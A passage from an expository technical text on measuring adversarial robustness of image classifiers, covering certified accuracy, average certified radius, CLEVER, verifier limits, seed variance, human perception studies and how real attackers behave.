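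The bounds hold only for the test inputs. A certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points as an estimate for other images from the same source if it was measured on 100 test images, and one point if it was measured on 10,000. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) aims for a stronger statement about untested inputs. It checks local robustness on a sample large enough to form a net in the learning-theory sense, meaning it contains a point from every sufficiently probable region of a chosen family. The local checks can be proofs or attacks, but with attacks the conclusion depends on how well the search finds adversarial examples.

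### Computing the distance itself

A complete verifier can find r(x) by bisection, as Brau and colleagues note. If r(x) lies between 0 and 0.4, the verifier first checks ε = 0.2. A proof of robustness means r(x) is between 0.2 and 0.4, and a counterexample means it is between 0 and 0.2. Ten checks narrow the range to a width of 0.0004. With a limit of five minutes per check, running ten checks on each of 100 images takes up to 83 hours, and a timeout leaves the range wider.

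Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, propose reporting how critical ε varies across images instead of accuracy at one fixed ε. An image's critical ε is the largest radius at which it stays robust. They found that complete verification took so much computation for some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks that it limited the precision of the distributions. They also found that most distributions for adversarially trained networks were not log-normal, so a mean and a spread on a logarithmic scale would not describe them fully.

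If a network's neurons compute powers instead of ReLUs, the boundary between two labels is the solution set of a polynomial equation. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses this to compute the exact distance from an input to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁² and the input is (0, 1). Setting the derivative of the distance along the curve to zero gives three candidates for the nearest point: (0, 0), at distance 1, and about (±0.71, 0.5), both at distance about 0.87. So r(x) is about 0.87. The method tracks all solutions of such equations, including complex ones, so it cannot miss the nearest point, as a local search might. But the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

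### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose researchers certify two classifiers, A and B, on the same five images, and both label all five correctly.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radii | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Average certified radius | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Median certified radius | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.25 | 20% | 100% |
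| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 20% | 0% |

A has the better average because of one image. The two are equal at 0.05, B is better at 0.25, and A is better at 0.5. B is the better choice for a system that must withstand changes of 0.25, but a paper that reported only the average would make A look better.

The rankings differ because the curves cross. A's certified accuracy is 100% up to a radius of 0.1 and 20% from there to 2.0. B's is 100% up to 0.3 and zero beyond. The average certified radius equals the area under the curve, which is 0.1 × 1 + 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.48 for A and 0.3 for B. A long, low tail can therefore outweigh much lower certified accuracy at the radii that matter. If one curve is above the other everywhere, the ranking is the same at every ε and for the average.

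*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed curves to make the analysis independent of the choice of threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that rankings can depend heavily on both the threshold and the distance function, and recommended curves as the standard tool. It also notes that approximating them for state-of-the-art classifiers takes a great deal of computation. Each curve uses only one norm, so a full comparison may need several curves.

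The table compares certificates, which may be smaller than the true distances. If the true distance of A's first four images is 0.4, A is robust on all five images at 0.25. Showing that B is more robust at that radius would also require attacking A. If an attack finds adversarial examples within 0.25 for three of the five images, A's true robust accuracy is at most 40%, below B's proved 100%.

### The case against the average certified radius

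ACR is especially common in work on randomized smoothing, where each image's radius depends on the share of noisy copies that get the most common label. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers on smoothing. Ten introduced a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

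Their simplest objection concerns a classifier that always gives the same label. On a balanced dataset with two classes, it is right on half of the images. Every noisy copy gets the same label, so the certified radius for those images is the largest that the number of copies N allows. This maximum grows without limit as N increases, and so does the ACR. Sun and colleagues compare this classifier with one that labels every image correctly and wins 90% of the votes on each (σ = 1, 99.9% confidence):

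| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant label | ACR, 90% of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of noisy copies increases, the lead in average certified radius (ACR) switches between the two classifiers twice, even though the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. With the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR is 1.9, while the other classifier's cannot exceed 1.28.

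These certificates are all correct. A constant classifier is robust at every radius, so its average distance is infinite. The problem is the averaging, which lets very large radii on some images offset errors on others.

Averaging also rewards work on easy images. With σ = 1, raising the winning label's share on one image from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising the correct label's share on a badly misclassified image from 0% to 76% adds about the same amount, but raising it only to 49% adds nothing because the correct label still lacks a majority.

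Sun and colleagues found this preference in trained networks. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent. CAT-RS is the strongest earlier method by ACR, and the last row shows a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit that metric.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
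| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

Their method makes three changes to training with Gaussian noise. After a warm-up phase, it discards images on which the classifier does poorly, it shows images with large radii more often, and it searches for noise of the same length that causes an error. The method reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. On ImageNet, it recovered between 85% and 97% of the gain that earlier methods made over plain noise training.

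These results show that a higher ACR need not mean better protection for most images. As Sun and colleagues say, they do not show that the earlier progress was worthless. CAT-RS certifies nearly three times as many images as noise training at radius 1.5, which is an advantage for anyone who needs that radius. Focusing on easy images also does not always lower accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images, with no other change, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.1 points. At σ = 1, the same step lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 4.7 points.

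As a replacement, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This suits a user who knows the required radius, but the curve may combine results from several classifiers, none of which matches it at every radius. If papers use different numbers of noisy copies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the correct label's vote share, measured with many copies. One classifier is then better than another if, for every share from 50% to 100%, it has more images above that share. If the distributions cross, neither classifier is better under this rule, which is more informative than an average that always ranks one above the other.

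### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER because attack results depend on the attack as well as on the network. It starts from a valid bound. If the score difference between the predicted label and label j is g_j, and L_j is the largest gradient norm of g_j in a region around x, the label cannot change within a distance of

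min over j of g_j(x) / L_j,

up to the radius of that region. For an ℓ2 distance the gradient norm is also ℓ2, and for an ℓ∞ distance it is the sum of absolute values. In the linear example the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the formula gives 2/5 and 2/7, both exact.

In a deep network the gradient varies, and its maximum is hard to find. CLEVER computes the gradient at random points, fits a distribution from extreme value theory to the largest norms, and uses the upper end of that distribution as L_j. The method works for large ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with the distances that strong attacks needed. But if the samples miss a steep region, the estimate of L_j may be too low and the score too high.

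*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case in which the CLEVER score fails completely. A classifier has one feature and score difference x − 0.3, so at x = 0.5 the distance to the boundary is 0.2. Rounding the input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before classifying it hardly moves the boundary, but it turns the function into a step function with zero slope almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so CLEVER returns the largest distance it can.

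CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, but that objection no longer applies if steep ramps connect the steps. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 random points all miss them. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He adds that rounding in ordinary software can have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

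*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses the network's scores before the final function, which may saturate, and samples many points, so it is likely to escape small areas with misleading gradients. This addresses some accidental failures but not a network built to deceive, and the reply acknowledges that layers such as input rounding need separate treatment. Weng and colleagues had also cited higher scores for networks with defensive distillation as support for their metric, but the 2018 reply lists distillation among the techniques that hide gradients, many of which had turned out to be ineffective. A July 2026 survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER can roughly compare ordinary networks, but its score is not a certificate of robustness.

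### Is it the network or the verifier?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the gap between them depends on the verifier. According to *DualApp* (2022), the largest radius that a verifier can prove measures both the network's robustness and the verifier's precision. One of the MTL-IBP networks described earlier gained about 12 points of certified accuracy when a complete verifier replaced a fast incomplete one. The time limit also affects certified accuracy, because an image that needs six minutes to verify counts as uncertified under a five-minute limit.

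A network can be robust without being easy to certify, or the reverse. Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be very hard to fool although nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier with tiny margins is easy to certify but not robust. A higher certified accuracy can therefore mean that a new training method made the network more robust, or only that it made the proofs easier.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats true robust accuracy as an unknown value within an interval that better verification narrows. Reporting the whole interval shows when networks cannot yet be ranked. For example, the intervals for Kaulen's narrower and wider CIFAR-10 networks overlapped, so their ranking was unresolved.

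Measuring how often a verifier fails to confirm true robustness requires networks already known to be robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) shows how to construct such networks, with a proof of robustness for each test case. Each construction targets a particular network design or verifier weakness, and users can gradually raise the difficulty while preserving robustness. Because every case is robust, a timeout or an "unknown" result is always a failure of the verifier. The constructed networks may differ from trained ones, so the failure rate does not apply directly to published results.

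### Where 8/255 comes from

Computers store images with 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels, or 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues used this radius for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and it has become standard. Kaulen and colleagues took their radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet from an earlier paper's protocol. Reusing these values makes results comparable across years, but it does not show that a camera or an attacker produces changes of that size.

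*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* argues that suitable thresholds necessarily depend on the data. Practice partly reflects this. Black and white digits tolerate larger changes than small colour photographs, and the usual radius for MNIST digits is 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 used for such photographs.

A small change in the radius can greatly change the share of images certified. Le and Cao certified ten ordinary MNIST networks at several ℓ∞ radii. The average share of certified images was 81.6% at 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. For images with 256 brightness levels, radii of 0.006 and 0.007 both allow each pixel to change by at most one level, so the two balls contain the same stored images. The 27-point drop between these radii therefore comes entirely from inputs with fractional brightness levels, which such an image file cannot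 contain.

Using one ε for all inputs is also a problem because some inputs are closer than others to a point where the correct label changes. In the earlier example of a machine that is too hot at 100 degrees or above, a radius of 3 is too large for a reading of 98, because the correct label changes inside the ball, and needlessly small for a reading of 60. A sensible radius for each reading would be its distance from 100, but nobody knows the corresponding distance for photographs.

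*VeNuS* (2022) instead searches for the largest region around an input in which the network is robust, allowing different limits for different features. It uses a verifier to find the directions in which the region can still grow. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 1 and 10 and a margin of 2. With one limit for both features, the largest safe ℓ∞ radius is 2/11, about 0.18. With separate limits, the first feature can move by almost 1 and the second by almost 0.1, which triples the area of the region.

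Such a region covers the input changes that leave the network's label the same, whether or not the label should change. If a network ignores a feature that matters, the region therefore becomes very wide in that direction. Engineers can use the region to find features the network wrongly ignores, but a large region alone is not evidence of quality. The same caution applies to the smoothing methods that choose the amount of noise for each image. Sun and colleagues note that early versions of these methods usually broke the mathematical guarantee, while later ones are sound.

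### Ten random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training a network, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao tested how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. They stopped training at a test accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars photographs. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per image.

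The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness at a radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness. Le and Cao also collected the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those on BRONet and LipNeXt. The gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

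Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing without information about the spread. The recommendation is sound, but the figure of 28.9 points probably does not apply to the surveyed papers. The experiment used one small architecture and ordinary training, whereas the surveyed papers study methods designed for certification. It also used radii where the curve is steep. The average fell by about 30 points for each 0.001 between 0.006 and 0.008, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference in radius of roughly 0.001, or 14%.

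Certified accuracy falls much more slowly with radius for networks built for certification. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by only 26 points between radii of 36/255 and 108/255. If changing the seed changed its radii by 14% as well, certified accuracy at 36/255 would move by about two points. That would still matter for small gains. If each network's certified accuracy had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single training runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, about as large as the 2.7-point gain Le and Cao list for BRONet.

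The 11.8 points in the Mars results are the largest of six values, and the other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3. With only 100 images, networks that each passed a random selection of images at the same rate would differ by four to five points by chance. The 11.8 points were not significantly above the largest published gain of 9.85 points (p = 0.17).

Training many networks and keeping the best helps only if the best network also does well on other images. Le and Cao split the images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so the networks that scored best were more robust, at least by the verifier's standard. On the Mars images the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. A user who deploys a single network can choose the best of ten, since a certificate applies to specific weights, but should measure that network's robustness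 again on fresh images. A researcher who presents the best seed as evidence for a training method overstates what the method achieves.

### Comparing training methods fairly

Differences in tuning can also be mistaken for progress. *CTBENCH* (2024) trained and evaluated certified training methods under the same conditions and tuned them with equal care. Almost all of them then did better than their original papers had reported, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

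Kaulen and colleagues argue that even this comparison relied too much on one setting per method. Certified training trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so each method offers a range of results. For example, suppose a method produces three networks:

- P has 80% ordinary and 60% certified accuracy.
- Q has 76% and 63%.
- R has 75% and 62%.

Q has higher standard and certified accuracy than R, so there is no reason to choose R. The choice between P and Q depends on the aim. Q is better on certified accuracy, which *CTBENCH* used for tuning, while P is better by 140 to 139 on the sum of the two accuracies, which the MTL-IBP paper used. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, which contain every network that no other network beats on both accuracies.

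On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gave the best results for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, a much older method, gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over its best published results. At 8/255 the methods performed similarly, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were best where ordinary accuracy had priority. Researchers could therefore have presented almost any of these methods as the best by choosing a suitable point on the front between ordinary and certified accuracy.

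Kaulen and colleagues also tested the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set, which they call clearly problematic. When they instead chose the settings on a separate fifth of the training images, every front got worse. Some loss is to be expected, because the best result of 300 training runs on the test images is partly due to luck. If the networks also had fewer images to learn from, that may explain part of the loss. The fronts cover only ℓ∞ changes at fixed radii, so they do not show which ε to use.

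### What a useful metric would need

A metric used to support a safety claim should err in a known direction. A metric used to compare classifiers should not depend on an arbitrary ε, be dominated by a few easy inputs, or change with the tool and its time limit. It should also be computable for networks that people use.

| Metric | Known direction of error | No single ε | No input dominates | Independent of tool and budget | Usable on large networks |
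|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical robust accuracy | yes, too high | no | yes | no | yes |
| Certified accuracy | yes, too low | no | yes | no | mainly with smoothing or special networks |
| Attack and certificate curves together | yes, one on each side | yes | yes | no, but the gap is visible | as for certified accuracy |
| Distribution of exact distances | exact | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average certified radius | yes, too low | yes | no | no | as for certified accuracy |
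| CLEVER | no | yes | depends on the summary | no | yes |

The distribution of exact distances meets every requirement except the last. For larger networks, the pair of curves comes closest to meeting them all, since it shows both where attacks have succeeded and where robustness has been proved. If the curves are far apart, users and researchers can't tell how robust the network is, and no summary of the certificates alone can change that. Webb and colleagues propose a failure rate for networks that verifiers cannot handle, but it measures failures under random changes rather than adversarial ones.

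None of these metrics accounts for the random seed, so a comparison of training methods needs several networks per method, trained with different seeds. It also needs images that weren't used for tuning. Shorter time limits could free up some of the computing time this requires. By cutting the limit to 100 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues saved enough time on their MTL-IBP networks to verify about five more sets of networks trained with other seeds.

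## Whether robustness in a ball matches human judgement and real attacks

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy rest on the assumption that every input in the ball should have the same label. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people images from inside the ball, including some designed to look like something else.

### What people see inside the ball

Two images can look alike but be far apart in every norm, as when a stroke shifts by one pixel. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether images that are close in a norm can look different. They recruited 399 people online for three studies, one for each norm, and each participant labelled 25 images. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw adversarial images that fooled a network from Mądry and colleagues but were not meant to mislead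 people. The last group saw images at a similar distance that were meant to mislead both people and the network.

For the ℓ0 study, a team member redrew digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. For the other two, a program looked for misclassified images with low structural similarity (a measure of how alike two pictures look) to the original. The table shows how often participants chose the original label, in per cent.

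| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

People who saw the redrawn digits rated their confidence in their answers at 4.2 on average on a five-point scale. For the altered photographs, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, so many of these pictures had probably become unclear rather than turned into a different object.

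The photograph results are evidence against using large radii. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is 12 times the radius of 0.5 common in work on smoothing. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. The ℓ0 result is a problem for the norm itself. The ordinary attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, slightly more than redrawing a digit did, so a limit that allows a typical attack also allows a typical redrawn digit.

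### Certified and wrong

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used such images to attack networks with robustness guarantees. They call an ordinary adversarial example sensitivity-based because the prediction changes although the true label does not. In an invariance-based example, the true label changes but the prediction stays the same.

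To turn an 8 into a 3, for instance, their program finds the training image of another digit that is nearest to the 8, allowing small rotations and shifts. For the ℓ0 norm, it then divides the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and applies only some of the clusters. For the ℓ∞ norm, it uses the full permitted change of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

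Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 program succeeded on 55% of images, with a median of 25 changed pixels. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% and the handmade changes on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the handmade changes on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had made at this radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but people changed their answer on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so any network that is robust at 0.4 would do about as badly. A radius of 0.4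 is therefore too large for MNIST, whichever network or verifier one uses.

A network can be this robust and still do well on the test set because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.4 raises a black pixel to 0.4 at most and lowers a white one to 0.6 at least, so a network that rounds every pixel at 0.5 recovers the original picture. It therefore ignores a grey stroke added to a black background, while a person sees the stroke and reads a different digit. Ordinary test images contain few strokes of this kind, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

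### Too sensitive or too invariant

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the image x a different true label. If a network is robust at x within a radius larger than ε*(x), it must make an error, because it gives the same label to x and to an image with a different true label. If the radius is smaller, the network may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the true label.

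One radius can prevent both failures only if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. The usual norms do not have this property. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. They then added random noise with the same ℓ2 norm to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible. A classifier should change its prediction for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but an ℓ2 ball that contains all noise of that size also contains the pineapple image.

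A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new image correctly by giving it the nearest example's label.

This objection applies to the property itself, because local robustness under a simple norm is not equivalent to correct behaviour at any radius around x. Local robustness can still serve as a necessary condition for correctness, provided that the radius is below ε*(x) and the pictures in the ball stay recognisable.

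Even training for a small radius can make a network agree less with human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at ℓ∞ radii up to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the invariance-based images, and even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Robustness at 0.1 does not require a network to ignore changes of 0.3, so the effect comes from the training method, not the definition. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the effect but did not remove it. The measurements used a small number of MNIST images, and the effect may be larger or smaller on photographs.

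### The standard radius on photographs

For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is much smaller than 0.4, and robust accuracy is still far below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss:

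L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. For images of perfect quality, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a computing budget between N and D. Earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With a better balance and more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unchanged images. They estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their best network needed a little over 10^21 operations, so the plateau is extrapolated across almost nine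 orders of magnitude.

In April 2026 this network still ranked first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. The same network modified with a method called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack lowers this to 73.10%. That attack uses a smooth approximation to get a useful gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. For comparison, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44.04%.

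Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each one. The people chose the original label for about 64% of the images on average, and GPT-4 for 44%. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

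The agreement between the two numbers may be a coincidence. The human figure assumes no errors on 7,371 images that nobody labelled for the study, and the attack targeted the network, not people. Some of the images are hard to recognise even without an attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that they labelled roughly 85% to 89% of the originals correctly. On that basis, about a third of the missing 9.5 points comes from images that people would have mislabelled anyway.

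Bartoldson and colleagues classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show the wrong object. The rest showed no clear object.

So the assumption of a constant label fails for at least 7% of the test images at 8/255, as judged by these four labellers. The true share may be higher, since the attack produced only one image per ball and did not search for images that mislead people. But most of the network's errors are real. It was wrong on 1,902 images that still counted as valid, and leaving out the invalid ones raises its robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%. This evidence supports using smaller radii for some images, but it does not fully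 explain the gap between networks and people.

The paper's abstract goes further and calls perfect robustness impossible. That is too strong if robustness means a constant label within the ball, because Leino and colleagues' nearest-image classifier achieves this for well-separated images. Such a classifier would have to disagree with people on the invalid images, and the benchmark would score it higher for doing so.

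### Classifiers in place of an expert

Verifiers also report counterexamples for which a person might accept the network's new label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues assume that an expert may accept several labels for one image. They call a counterexample a false positive if the expert would accept the network's new label for the changed image. For example, a sloppy 0 may also look like a 6, so a network that switches from "0" to "6" after a tiny change has not clearly made a mistake.

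An expert cannot examine thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the expert with a group of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of the group chose it. They ran α,β-CROWN on three small networks for each dataset, at ℓ∞ radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

The reported false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 cover only one network per dataset at one radius. Adding up all the published counts gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

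Afzal and colleagues also checked the group's decisions by hand for those two networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the group | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| Total false positives by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its own counts.)

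The group of classifiers found fewer than half of the false positives on MNIST and fewer than a quarter on CIFAR-10. It also misclassified 17 genuine errors as false positives. Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues found when adversarial images for one network fooled another. If a change fools a third of the group, the group will accept the wrong label. A group of classifiers can therefore pick out suspicious cases for a person to check, but its output is not evidence of how an expert would label them.

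Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to let a network return any label that the group accepted for the original image. For the MNIST network in the table, false positives fell to 3.2% of the counterexamples, but the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, because the verifier usually found another counterexample with a label that nobody would accept. Requiring a single label is therefore a flaw in the definition for ambiguous images, at any radius, but it accounts for few of the failures here.

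### Robustness to other changes

Robustness in one norm implies some robustness in another, because a ball in one norm contains a smaller ball in the other. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a sixteenth of the common ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Conversely, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2.3/255. A certificate guarantees nothing beyond these limits, so any further protection has to be tested by experiment. Robustness can also be lost at a larger radius in the same norm. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

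Sometimes two kinds of robustness are incompatible. Suppose images have one strong pixel and 100 weak ones. In class A the strong pixel is 1 and the weak ones are 0.6, and in class B they are 0 and 0.4. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can lower all the weak pixels of a class A image to 0.4. An attacker who may change one pixel can raise the strong pixel of a class B image to 1. Both end up with the same image, so no classifier can be right in both cases, and a designer has to decide which attacker matters more.

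*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, easily defined kind of change is probably too narrow to represent what a deployed model will encounter. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues followed this up in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with a set of ImageNet attacks outside the usual norms. They concluded that existing measures of robustness do not capture how well a network withstands attacks it has not seen in training.

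*Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It reports that testing several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing a single norm misses. However, its ℓ∞ radii went up to 0.3, three times the change that misled most participants in Sharif and colleagues' study, so a changed prediction at the largest radii may well be correct.

Natural changes mostly lie outside the balls too. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe ImageNet-C, a standard test set with 75 corruptions such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Brightening a picture by 10% of the full range changes it by more than three times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training improved accuracy on images with corruptions that alter fine detail, such as noise,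 but reduced it for corruptions that alter the image smoothly, such as fog and reduced contrast. Tramèr and colleagues cite this work and two other studies as evidence that training for one norm can reduce robustness to other small changes.

Robust networks can also be less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design. At the standard ℓ∞ radius, every robust network was less accurate on these images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points where a direct match existed. Under the ℓ2 norm, some robust networks were about as accurate as the ordinary reference network. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the norm and radius. For a system that faces fog and dirt but no attacker, several points of ordinary accuracy are a lot to give up for protection against changes that rarely occur.

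### What attackers do

Attackers of deployed systems seem to rarely use the methods that researchers test. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue from industrial case studies that real attackers generally rely on simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. Spammers' misspellings and the cropped video streams that Gilmer and colleagues describe are simple tactics that require neither access to the model nor knowledge of machine learning.

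A certificate for a small norm ball does not cover such edits. Cropping a frame and enlarging it moves almost every edge, so the distance is large, as with the stroke shifted by one pixel. Printed patches and stickers can also make the distance large, and Gupta and Passerone cite studies in which they are among the most common ways to attack vision models in the physical world. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image alters only 5% of the pixels, but it can turn black pixels white, so its ℓ∞ size can be as large as 1.

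Brau and colleagues also note that small adversarial changes rarely arise by chance. If attackers do not compute them either, a proof of robustness at radius 8/255 protects against changes that hardly ever occur at present. This is a stronger practical objection than the one based on studies of human perception, because choosing a smaller radius does not answer it. The objection is to norm balls as a model of current attacks, so it would not apply to a proof that covers the edits attackers do make.

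The evidence about attackers is also limited, because investigators can only document attacks that somebody noticed, and imperceptible changes are harder to notice than a misspelt word. Attackers also have no reason to compute gradients while something easier works. If defenders stop the simple tactics, gradient-based attacks may become worth the effort, and they do not necessarily require the deployed network's weights. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who train a substitute model and rely on its adversarial examples to fool the target too. A company that sells a malware detector has to expect gradient-based attacks sooner than one that sorts holiday photographs.
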